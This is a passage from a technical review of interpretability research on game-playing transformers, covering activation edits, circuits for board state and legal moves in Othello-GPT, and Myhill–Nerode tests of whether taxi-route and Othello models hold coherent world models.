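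Nanda and colleagues replaced the optimisation with a single addition at each layer, *x*′ = *x* + α**d**, where **d** is a linear probe's direction for the new content of the square. To flip D5 in the example, they would add the direction for "D5 is mine", and to remove the disc they would add the one for "D5 is empty". They compared the two methods on 1,000 test cases:

| Edit | Errors without an edit | Errors with gradient steps | Errors with vector addition |
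|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Vector addition works at least as well and is easier to interpret. The same vector for "D5 is mine" has to make different moves legal on different boards, depending on the surrounding discs. A vector that only raised the scores of certain moves could not do this, so later layers must be combining the edited square with the rest of the board.

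*MetaOthello* reports that, in networks trained on more than one variant of Othello, directions learned on one variant worked nearly as well for editing the board in another as that variant's own directions.

### Choosing the layers and the strength

Li and colleagues expected an edit at one layer to be ineffective, because attention heads in later layers can bring back unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, and a probe at the next layer found it back in its original colour. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the disc stayed flipped. Editing every layer from 4 to 8 worked best. They suggest that earlier layers don't yet represent the board reliably, and that editing only the last layers leaves too little computation for working out the new moves.

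Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that the network may still use older information in the residual stream, or that it may compensate for the edit, as some language models do when researchers disable one of their components.

Later experiments showed that editing a single layer can be enough, if it is the right one. Karvonen deleted pieces from the board inside his 8-layer chess network by editing one layer at a time, then measured how often the network's moves were legal on the board without the deleted piece. With no edit, 41% were legal. Editing the fifth layer raised the rate to 85.5%, editing the last barely changed it, at 42.5%, and editing the first lowered it to 7.7%.

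*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an eight-layer Othello network. Single edits worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed after layer 6 or later, although probes could still read the board there. When the researchers blocked the attention heads in the last two layers from attending to earlier moves, predictions hardly worsened. By then, the network has apparently collected the information it uses from earlier moves and is calculating legal moves, so editing the board is too late to change its predictions.

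Hazineh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing the network's predictions with and without edits. They took a position with two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network on move B, edited its activation to represent the board after move A, and checked whether its predictions resembled those it made after move A. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though the probes were 99.5% accurate there. The layer where probes read the board most accurately may therefore be a poor place to edit it.

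The effect of an edit also depends on its strength. Davis and colleagues scaled their vectors to half the length of the normalised activation in their chess network. Much smaller edits had little or no effect, and edits more than ten times as strong produced nonsense. The right strength may also depend on how far the game has progressed. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, recommend reducing it exponentially as the input gets longer.

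One might instead choose the strength that makes the probe give a particular reading. If A is the activation, P the probe's direction for a piece and V the vector to subtract, then subtracting *s*V brings the probe's score for the piece to a target *t* when

*s* = (A·P − *t*) / (V·P).

Karvonen tried this with a target of −10, and it did one or two percentage points worse than using the same strength every time. Making the probe output the right value is evidently not quite the same as changing the network's moves to match.

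Lee and colleagues instead tried strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 separately for every test case and got almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. This shows that a suitable strength nearly always exists, but not that any one strength works reliably. Karvonen found a similar gap, with about 98% legal moves when he searched for a strength for each move and 92% with a fixed one.

### Boards that no game can reach

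An edit could succeed merely by pushing the activation towards one that the network produces in a familiar game, so that the network gives the continuation it learned for that game. To rule this out, Li and colleagues tested 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. Editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones.

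No legal game can reach the altered board in our example. White's first move always leaves three discs of each colour, and Black's next move flips at least one white disc, so White can't have more than two discs after three moves. With D5 flipped, White has three. The network cannot have learned how to continue from this board, because no training game contains it. If it still predicts B5, D3, D7 and F5, it must be applying something like the rules of the game to the altered record.

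Brodjian and colleagues point out that the code Li and colleagues used flips a disc on a real board without guaranteeing that a game could reach the result. They therefore searched exhaustively for games that led to each of their own altered boards, and found that 441 were reachable, 555 were unreachable and four were undecided.

Their score, the *Edit Index*, covers only the squares where the edit changes which moves are legal. It is +1 if the predictions there match the altered board and −1 if they match the original. With vector edits, it was +0.79 for reachable boards and +0.84 for unreachable ones. Without an edit, it was −0.93 for both. The model's familiarity with certain positions therefore can't explain why these edits work.

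### Deleting a chess piece

For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen let his network choose a move, such as advancing the white pawn on c2. He then subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, left the text of the game unchanged and sampled five new moves. He compared the results with two boards, the original and one without the piece:

| Network | Legal on altered board, no edit | Legal on altered board, edited | Legal on original board, edited |
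|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

Most moves by other pieces are legal on both boards, so a network that only stopped moving the deleted piece would score well. The rise from about 41% to over 90% is therefore less conclusive than it looks. The last column provides better evidence. In the larger network, 92.0% of moves were legal on the altered board but only 85.4% on the original, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the altered board. Moving the queen from d3 to c2 would be one such move, because it is legal only if c2 is empty.

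When Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe's readings of the other white pawns also became less distinct. This is probably because the directions for white pawns on different squares overlap, so subtracting one weakens the others.

Davis and colleagues also deleted chess pieces, and they checked whether any edit of the same size would have the same effect. Adding a random vector of equal length left the network's top prediction unchanged in 98.75% of cases, while the probe-based edit left it unchanged in only 0.05%. The effect therefore depended on the direction of the edit, not just its size.

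As a control, they also added the network's own activation from six tokens later in the game. Only 62% of the probability then went to moves legal on the later board, and 55% to moves legal on the original one. This result is weaker evidence about precision, because adding one full activation to another mixes two complete boards.

In a single demonstration, they changed four squares at once. White had moved a pawn to e4 and Black had replied with a pawn to d5. The network put 75.8% probability on capturing the d5 pawn. The edit moved that pawn back to d7 and advanced Black's e7 pawn to e5, where it blocked White's e4 pawn. The network then put almost no probability on moving the e4 pawn and 76% on moving the d2 pawn.

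The same technique works for features with no location on the board, such as player skill. Karvonen took the average activation in games between strong players, subtracted the average in games between weak players, and added the resulting skill vector to the 16-layer network. In games that began with 20 random moves, the network's score against Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. This is a less exact test than deleting a piece, because no rule specifies which moves a stronger player should make.

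### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues also used edits to show which squares contribute to a prediction. They start with the probability *p*₀ of a move, edit one square and record the new probability *p*ₛ. The square's *saliency* is

Sₛ = *p*₀ − *p*ₛ.

Repeating this for every square gives a *latent saliency map*, a picture of the board coloured by how much each square supports the move. For the network trained on random games, the highlighted squares were mostly those that made the move legal, while for the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to strategy, since expert moves depend on the whole board.

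The second map may be less reliable. Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results editing the championship network, so some of the additional squares could be side effects of the edits.

A saliency map made by changing one square at a time can also miss squares that matter. In our example, White's move to C4 flanks C5 in one direction and D4 in another. Flipping C5, D4 or either of the white discs at the far ends breaks only one line, so C4 remains legal. Li and colleagues noted this problem and also found that when a move flips several discs in one line, only the nearest disc has a high saliency, because flipping one further along just shortens the line.

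Using probabilities creates the opposite problem. Flipping D5 leaves C4 legal but adds four other legal moves, so a network that splits probability evenly among legal moves would lower C4 from 1/2 to 1/6. D5 would then have a saliency of 1/3 although it has no bearing on whether C4 is legal. Hazineh and colleagues made their maps from the network's raw scores, which should reduce this problem because the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Their maps also covered moves that were illegal on the original board, and the scores of these moves rose when an edit made them legal.

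### What a successful edit leaves open

A successful edit shows that a direction can change the network's predictions to fit the altered board, but not that the network normally depends on that information alone. Nanda and colleagues converted the activation after every layer into move predictions and compared these with the probes' readings of the board. From about move 30, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may have a simpler method for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. Edits still worked in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so an edit can control the output even when the network seems to have another way to find the right moves.

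An edit can succeed without leaving everything else intact. Brodjian and colleagues measured the share of the error across all moves that an edit removes. The score is 1 when the predictions match the altered board perfectly and 0 when the edit brings no improvement. Vector edits on standard Othello scored 0.70. Earlier studies' nearly perfect error counts are compatible with this, because a network can rank all the legal moves at the top and still give them the wrong probabilities.

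A random vector is also a weak control, because most random directions have little effect on a network. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) shows this in a large chess network that evaluates moves. A piece is *pinned* when moving it would expose its own king to attack. Editing along a direction for pins changed the network's evaluations, which would normally count as evidence that the network uses that direction. But a nearly perpendicular direction for a broader concept, the alignment of a king with an attacking piece, had a larger effect at the same strength. The network's recommended move also rarely changed. A better control would be the direction for a related fact that should *not* produce the predicted change, such as the contents of a neighbouring square.

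This objection is weaker against board edits in Othello than against edits that only shift an evaluation, because a board edit has to produce a particular list of moves.

### When an edit fails

A failed edit is just as easy to misread, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength, or the network may store the fact in a form that the probe's direction doesn't match. Spies and colleagues suspect that earlier attempts to edit mazes failed because of such a mismatch, since one of their networks split its representation of each passage between a specific feature and a general one.

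Brodjian and colleagues tested this possibility with a second method, the *inverse map*. They trained a small network to predict the activation from the board, then replaced the whole activation with the small network's prediction for the altered board. Unlike a probe-based edit, this method doesn't require a separate direction for each square.

They compared the methods on networks trained on simplified versions of Othello. In one version, players may place a disc next to any of their own discs, and discs never change colour. Legal moves still depend on colour, and linear probes read the board almost perfectly, but every probe-based edit failed, as did an inverse map fitted to the whole game. An inverse map fitted only to activations from the move they were editing succeeded, with an Edit Index of +0.86. The network was using colour information that the probe-based edits did not control.

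In another version, players must still flank enemy discs but no discs flip. Every game then fills the board in the same checkerboard pattern, so each square can only hold one colour. Probes were 100% accurate, even on a network with random weights, but every editing method failed. Here the edits probably failed because the network has no separate record of colour. It doesn't need one, because the colour of any occupied square is already determined by its position.

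Results from the inverse map can also be misleading. Brodjian and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next view of two discs moving across a flat space, with each view a single row of pixels. Vector edits could make a probe read a disc's new position exactly, but they hardly changed the predicted view. The inverse map did move the disc in that view. But when they decoded the activations at each layer, they found a rough picture of the next view already forming midway through the network. They concluded that the map had worked by writing an approximation of that picture, so its success did not show that the network stored the disc's position.

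## How Othello-GPT works out the board and the legal moves

Successful edits show that Othello-GPT predicts moves from its record of the board, but they don't show how it produces that record. Othello-GPT can't store the board and update it after every move for a whole game, as an ordinary program would. Researchers have traced some of what it does instead to individual attention heads and neurons.

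### Why eight layers cannot replay sixty moves

In the three-move game C5, C6, D6, the last move can turn D5 black only because C6 had just turned it white. Replaying a game therefore requires working out the full board after each move before applying the next.

In a transformer, each of these steps takes a layer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an attention head can read only what the layers before its own wrote at earlier moves, so a head in the third layer can read only what the first two wrote there. If the first layer completed the board after the first move, the second layer could use it to complete the board after the second move, and so on. Eight layers would reach only the eighth move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a full replay would need 60 layers.

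The network also couldn't use the finished board from the previous move to compute the current one if it finished every board in the same layer. If all the boards were complete after the sixth layer, heads in the seventh could read the previous board, but the current board would already be finished too. Any board information that the network brings forward to compute the current board must therefore be only partly computed itself, according to a comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong.

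### Heads that collect the moves

The easiest part of the board to work out is which squares are empty, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Before the first attention heads run, the activation at a move encodes only that move and its place in the sequence. A linear probe on this activation tells empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy. Just after the first-layer heads, the accuracy is 98.9%.

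Nanda and colleagues checked from the weights alone that these heads are responsible. For each square, they calculated what a first-layer head would write after attending to the move on that square, then compared it with the probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 would mean opposite directions. The heads in effect write "not empty" for every move they attend to. A working note linked to the LessWrong post, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, adds that the current token marks the square just played, while the heads mark the squares played earlier. One head mainly covers the previous move and another the move before that.

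Colour is harder to work out. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to one player's moves, so their attention alternates between odd and even positions. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Jim Maar (2025) reports that most of the network's heads do this. Their attention is nearly the same in every game and usually weaker for earlier moves, so it depends mainly on how long ago a move was played and hardly on which move it was.

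The alternation makes sense because "mine" and "theirs" swap with every move. A disc that was "mine" two moves ago is still "mine" if nobody has flipped it, so a head that attends to a position an even number of moves back can copy the label, while a head that attends an odd number back has to reverse it.

### Old colours and new flips

The network also keeps a linear record of which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained probes to read it, and the probes' F1 score rose from 0.75 after the first layer to 0.97 after the sixth. To test whether the network uses this record, they picked a disc that had just changed colour and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activation. In the three-move game, this edit to D5 should make the network treat the disc as still white, which would give White four more legal moves. The network averaged 0.486 errors against the altered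 board with the edit and 1.686 without it.

The edit clearly works, but less well than adding the direction for a disc's new owner, which left 0.10 errors. The two tests used different cases, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the record of flips only partly determines a disc's colour.

Maar proposes that the network combines this record with earlier boards in two steps. The attention heads would first copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. The result would be roughly the colour the disc had after its last flip. The MLP block would then only have to add the new disc and apply the latest flips.

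In one of his examples, the network wrongly represented D3 as white before the latest move. The second-layer heads corrected this to black, apparently because D3 had turned black three moves earlier and that flip carried extra weight. A neuron in the same layer's MLP block then recorded that the latest move had flipped D3 to white.

To measure how much this account explains, Maar reduced the input of the attention heads to the directions for "mine", "theirs" and "flipped", plus the average activation. Over 64,000 games, the simplified heads agreed with the real ones on the colour of 81.8% of discs, compared with 50% expected by chance. With the "flipped" direction alone, they agreed on 76.8%. Maar calls his account a rough approximation, which is consistent with these results.

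### Legal moves before the complete board

From about move 30, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network does not always work out the whole board first.

The test may be unfair, because a single misread square in a distant corner makes the whole board count as incomplete. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried accepting boards that were 90% correct, and also tried counting only the squares that make each legal move playable. The model still often worked out the legal moves before the board.

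Late in the game, the network could use a simpler method that combines "this square is empty" with "my discs surround it". Edits to the board still change its predictions at this stage, so it can't rely on that method alone. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may run several methods side by side, or that it may make a rough guess in early layers and refine it from the board in later ones.

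The probes' lower accuracy late in the game might also be connected to a second method of finding legal moves. The network may not need an accurate board late in the game because it has this method, or it may have learned the method because it represents late boards poorly.

### One local rule

Lin and colleagues looked at individual neurons and concluded that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. Their main example is a neuron in the second layer that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied.

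A4 is on the top edge, and the other squares lie below it in the same column. Suppose Black has just played A4. White moves next, so black discs are now "theirs" and white discs "mine". Here are four possible columns before the move:

| B4 | C4 | D4 | E4 | F4 | Discs flipped in the column | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | white | white | black | any | B4, C4, D4 | marks all three "theirs", correctly |
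| white | empty | white | black | any | none | nothing, correctly |
| white | white | white | white | empty | none | marks all three "theirs", wrongly |
| black | white | white | black | any | none | marks all three "theirs", correct only for B4 |

In the last three cases, A4 has to be legal because of another line, along the top row or a diagonal. The rule goes wrong because it never checks whether there is a black disc at the far end of the white ones, or whether B4 is already black. It doesn't need to check whether D4 is occupied, because one of the four starting discs is there.

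A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, checks the rule in 50 games. The neuron fired in 44 and did not fire in the other six, where B4 or C4 was empty. In 37 of the 44, both B4 and C4 really were "theirs". In the remaining seven, at least one was "mine", and the network needed more layers to reach the right answer, but it always reached it by the fifth layer.

The note also traces how the network checks whether B4 is occupied. If it is, three first-layer heads carry this information to the position of A4, where it keeps a second neuron off. If B4 is empty, the second neuron fires and blocks the first. The note doesn't trace the corresponding check for C4.

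This explanation of a neuron is unusually complete, but the neuron contributes little. In the note's opening position, the rule accounts for 20% to 25% of the change in the network's representation of C4 between the first and second layers. Lin and colleagues present as a conjecture the claim that thousands of similar rules account for the rest, and they can't rule out that the network has also learned a single compact algorithm.

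### Neurons that recognise legal moves

The neurons that compute legal moves from the board are easier to describe. A move is legal if it flanks a line of enemy discs, so the ways a square can be playable differ in the direction of the line and the number of discs in it. After the moves C5, C6 and D6, for example, White can play C4 in two of these ways, because it flanks C5 to the right and D4 below.

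Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns on the whole board, but 76 of them are for the four central squares, where nobody can play, so 960 matter in practice. In the fifth, sixth and seventh layers, they looked for neurons that fire when a particular square is playable through any pattern in a certain set. Neurons with an F1 score above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns.

Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last layer evens out the probabilities, since each move in the training games is a random choice among the legal moves.

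Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rules by training a decision tree for each neuron. The tree predicted the neuron's activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs that move flipped, using at most four tests per prediction. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

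The limit of four tests probably leaves out some neurons that follow exact rules, because confirming that a move flanks four discs requires checking six squares: the empty square, the four with enemy discs, and the one at the far end with the player's own disc.

Singh and colleagues then replaced all the neurons in a layer that the trees described well with the trees' outputs, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Performance fell sharply when they instead removed those neurons or held them at their average activation, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

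In a more specific test, they chose two patterns for each square and switched off the neurons that respond to one of them. If the trees are right, the move should become less likely when it is legal through that pattern, but not when it is legal through the other. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area:

| Probability of the move falls below | Legal through the targeted pattern | Legal through the other pattern |
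|---|---|---|
| 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% |
| 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect is selective but incomplete. In about two-thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise it. The neurons were less specific for the 12 squares next to the centre.

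Those other ways probably don't involve a second copy of the board, at least not a linear one. Singh and colleagues removed the directions that their board probe uses from the activations after the sixth layer, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, the same as random guessing among three answers.

Maar ran a stricter test on the neurons that compute flips and got a negative result. He listed rules of the form "flip this many discs in this direction, up to this disc" and matched neurons to them. For each move, he held every neuron at its average except those matched to the rules that applied. In most layers, the network's record of flips was no more accurate than when he held all the neurons at their averages.

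He regards this as mild evidence against the heuristics account. It is mild because he tested only one family of rules, used a loose criterion for matching neurons to them and can't rule out a bug. His result is also compatible with that of Singh and colleagues, who did not switch off the poorly described neurons. Simple rules may describe many neurons even if a handful of those neurons are not enough on their own.

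### Whether many local rules make a world model

Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it. She and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the findings of Nanda and colleagues. But she expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use, and she thinks nobody has shown this for Othello-GPT. She argues that if Lin and colleagues are right, the network resembles Ptolemy's epicycles, a large collection of special devices that predicted the planets' positions fairly well. Such a network couldn't adapt to a 10×10 board, for example.

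That example isn't a clean test because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so it couldn't take moves there as input, however abstract its representations were. Rare positions on the ordinary board would test the same idea more fairly.

The rules that Lin and colleagues found are disconnected, but together they produce a board that a linear probe reads with over 99% accuracy and that later layers use. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) goes further than Mitchell by suggesting that researchers who look for a coherent Othello board find only disconnected pieces, which confuses the rules with the board they produce.

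Nanda, by contrast, describes a world model as something that many early circuits compute together and many later circuits use, which would lead us to expect hundreds of small rules that compute the board or use it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also set no condition on how the network computes the board. They require only that the board be in the activations and affect the output. Othello-GPT has a world model by that standard. Mitchell's standard is stricter, so part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means.

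A commenter on the LessWrong post questions whether "many local rules" and "an algorithm" are alternatives. A circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps also consists of many small logical operations, none of which looks like addition. The important question is whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules.

A single rule generates all 960 legal-move patterns. It requires an empty square, then a line of enemy discs, then one of the player's own. The neurons that detect these patterns almost perfectly could be applying the rules of Othello in parallel. The A4 rule, by contrast, leaves out the disc at the far end, so it is wrong in some positions. "Bag of heuristics" seems to describe how the network computes the board better than it describes how the network finds legal moves.

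Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system that only memorises needs a description that grows with the number of training examples, while a system with real understanding needs only a few reusable principles. Othello-GPT would fall in between, because thousands of local rules are far more compact than 20 million games but far less compact than the rules of Othello.

### What errors should look like

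The two accounts are easier to tell apart by the mistakes they predict. If the network relies on rules that are only usually right, its errors should cluster in positions where several rules fail together and no later rule corrects them. An example would be a long column of white discs with no black disc at the end, just after Black plays A4. Errors should also be more common in positions that rarely occur in training. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network's rare predictions of illegal moves may come from such edge cases.

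If the network uses its internal record of the board to predict moves, its illegal predictions should usually come from errors in that record. The predicted move should be legal on the board as the network has recorded it, and correcting the errors should make the prediction legal on the real board.

Both predictions can be true, because a network could build a board from imperfect rules and then consistently use that board to choose moves. Clustered errors alone would not refute the world-model account. Illegal moves that don't fit the recorded board would count against that account, or at least show that the network sometimes chooses moves without using the board.

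Chess networks provide some evidence that low error rates can hide rare failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* reports that for most of its networks, at least one method of choosing the opponent's moves could force the network to make an illegal move almost every time. This is consistent with the networks using an incomplete set of rules, but an inaccurate internal representation of the board could produce the same result.

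### Detecting rule violations

Cao and colleagues sorted illegal Othello moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves that flank no discs, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Of 1,000 games the network generated by sampling from its own predictions, 115 contained an illegal move.

According to the formula in the appendix, the 7.1% figure at move 58 is the cumulative probability of at least one illegal move up to that point, averaged over the games that are still legal. The main text instead describes it as the probability that the next move is illegal. Spread evenly over the game, 7.1% would be about 0.13% per move. A cumulative probability rises even when the risk per move is constant, so the curve doesn't show that late moves are riskier.

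Cao and colleagues then tested whether an illegal move can be detected from activations. They replaced one move in each legal game with an illegal one. A linear probe trained on labelled examples classified moves as legal or illegal with 89% accuracy.

They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures the distance between the activations at consecutive moves and compares it with the usual distance at that stage of the game. It flags a move as suspicious if these distances become unusually short from that move on, compared with the four before it.

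The detector's *AUROC*, the probability that a random illegal move gets a higher score than a random legal one, was 0.68, where chance is 0.5. The detector did better on moves that flank nothing (0.76) than on moves to an occupied square (0.60). Using distances between the features of a gated sparse autoencoder raised the overall AUROC to 0.75. At the threshold the researchers chose for the original activations, the detector wrongly flagged 37% of legal moves.

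The researchers inserted the illegal moves themselves, so the results show that the network processes an illegal input differently, but not that the detector would catch the network's own mistakes. The detector also needs several later moves before it can classify a move, and in these tests the later moves came from a game on a different board. Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested for a causal link, for example by pushing the activations towards one kind of violation and checking whether the network then predicts it.

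## Testing whether the internal map is consistent: the Manhattan taxi model

Probes and edits examine one position at a time, so they don't show whether a network treats two routes to the same place alike. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised tests for this and applied them to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. The transformers nearly always made legal turns but did badly on the tests, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformers' world models were incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the best of these networks and attribute most of its errors to losing track of its position on that map.

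### Why legal moves prove little

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a network always allows exactly the legal next moves, it also allows exactly the legal sequences. Checking one move at a time would therefore be enough if the network's predictions were perfect, but a network can be right nearly all the time and still have no information about the state.

Their example is a variant of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that hold *n* discs each, and they continue until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. Suppose a model ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. With *n* = 1,000, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷ = 99.3% of possible positions. In those positions, all of the model's predictions are legal.

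Two boards that differ by a single disc allow the same moves until the column with the extra disc fills up. Testing whether a network distinguishes them therefore requires following the game to that point.

Manhattan has a milder version of the problem. The taxi networks use eight compass directions, so there are at most 255 sets of legal turns for 4,580 intersections. Many intersections must share a set, and a network could confuse two that do without immediately making an illegal turn.

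### What the Myhill–Nerode theorem adds

The tests apply to any domain that works as a *deterministic finite automaton*, meaning that it has a finite number of states and each legal move from a state leads to exactly one next state. Othello and Manhattan taxi rides both qualify. A ride may end only at its destination, so a taxi's state consists of its current intersection and its destination, which makes about 21 million states.

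A town with four corners is enough to show how the tests work. A is in the north-west, B in the north-east, C in the south-west and D in the south-east. Two-way streets connect A with C, C with D, and D with B, but no street connects A with B. If we ignore destinations, these are the legal moves:

| Corner | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A | S (to C) |
| B | S (to D) |
| C | N (to A), E (to D) |
| D | N (to B), W (to C) |

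A taxi that starts at A and drives south, then east, ends at D. So does a taxi that starts at D and drives north, then south. From then on, any sequence of moves that is legal for one taxi is legal for the other.

For any two different corners, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. The move E separates C from D because it is legal only from C. S is the only legal move from both A and B, so no single move separates them, but S followed by E does. From A, a taxi can go south to C and then east to D. From B, it goes south to D and can't go east.

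The Myhill–Nerode theorem, proved in the 1950s, generalizes this. Two routes belong to the same group if every continuation is legal after both or illegal after both. If the number of groups is finite, it equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that produces the same legal routes. The town has four groups, one for each corner. We can therefore find out which states a network distinguishes by comparing the continuations it allows after different routes, without looking at its activations.

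### Compression and distinction

A trained network gives every move at least a tiny probability, so the tests need a cut-off. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

The *compression* test takes two routes to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. Suppose that after the route from A to D the network gives N 60% and W 40%, but after the route from D back to D it gives N 99.5% and W 0.5%. Its top prediction is legal both times, but it accepts W after only one of the routes, so it fails on this pair. The compression score is the average share of pairs that pass.

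The *distinction* test takes routes to two different states, such as A and B. It uses the *Myhill–Nerode boundary*, the set of continuations that are legal from A and illegal from B, excluding any whose opening moves already separate A from B. The boundary contains two continuations of up to five moves: S, E and S, N, S, E. The sequence S, E, N is excluded because its first two moves already separate the states.

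Let T be this true boundary and let K be the set of continuations that the network accepts after the route to A and rejects after the route to B. Then

recall = |T ∩ K| / |T|.

For precision, let K₀ be the boundary implied by the network, which is K without the continuations whose opening moves already separate the two routes. Let R be all the continuations that really are legal from A and illegal from B. Then

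precision = |K₀ ∩ R| / |K₀|.

Recall is low when the network misses real differences between states, and precision is low when its predictions imply differences that don't exist in the streets. The compression score is the same precision, calculated for two routes that lead to the same state. The same continuations are valid after both routes, so the precision is 0 if the network accepts any continuation after only the first route. If there is no such continuation, Vafa and colleagues set the precision to 1.

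A hypothetical network that records only whether the taxi is in the north or the south of the town shows why both tests are necessary. In the north it predicts S, and in the south it gives N 60%, E 20% and W 20%. Its top prediction is always legal, and it passes every compression test because two routes to the same corner end in the same half of town. But it accepts both "S, E" and "S, N, S, E" after routes to A and after routes to B, so its recall for the pair A and B is 0.

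Manhattan has too many possible continuations to check them all. To test compression on a pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues have the network generate 30 complete continuations after one route, then check the probability it gives each move in them after the other route. The pair fails if any move has a probability below 1%. If the continuations averaged 80 moves, the check would cover 2,400 moves, and a network that fell below the cut-off on just 0.03% of moves, independently of one another, would fail about half the pairs.

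### How the taxi and Othello networks scored

The best-performing taxi network, which Beckmann and colleagues later examined, learned from 91 million random routes. Each training sequence lists an origin, a destination, the turns as compass directions and an end marker. The network has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

By the usual measures it is excellent. Its top prediction is legal almost 100% of the time, and 99% of the rides it generates between new pairs of intersections are valid. A linear probe on its last layer identifies the current intersection with 99% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues then applied their own tests to this network and to the two versions of Othello-GPT:

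| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The taxi network almost always distinguishes different states, but half the time it treats two routes to the same state differently. The compression score measures how often it treats such routes the same. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next move, the network scored 100%, so the differences appear further along the ride. Networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes had compression scores of 10% or less.

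Othello-GPT passes both tests when trained on random games, but the version trained on championship games fails. Part of this failure may reflect the habits of strong players, since the model could put a legal but bad move below the 1% cut-off after one opening and above it after another. The test boards also came from random games, which rarely resemble championship play. Each board had to occur in at least two of 1,000 random games, so nearly all must have been early positions.

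Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21 because, given two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. The highest score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 (110B), although the paper's text says no model exceeded 0.40.

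The taxi network's compression score depends heavily on the cut-off. In a smaller sample, it was 0.16 with a cut-off of 10%, 0.46 with 1%, 0.79 with 0.01% and 0.99 with 0.0001%. Vafa and colleagues say their conclusion holds at every cut-off, since the lowest one reduces distinction recall to 0.11. But at 0.01%, recall is still 0.97, so the network looks much more consistent than in the main results.

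A perfect predictor would pass with any cut-off, because the test compares routes of equal length and what comes next on a random route depends only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far. But with a cut-off of 1%, for example, an imperfect network can fail because it gives a legal move a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other, a difference that would hardly matter in practice. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticizes the cut-off as ad hoc and instead tests whether a network can be forced into illegal moves. This method needs no cut-off, but it can't detect legal moves that the network wrongly rules out.

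### Maps with impossible streets

To show what the errors imply, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from each network's rides. They had the network generate a ride for each of 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm keeps all the real intersections and adds the real street for each legal move. For an illegal move, it adds a new street from that intersection in the stated direction. It chooses the end point, within half a mile in the main version, that makes as many of the following moves legal as possible.

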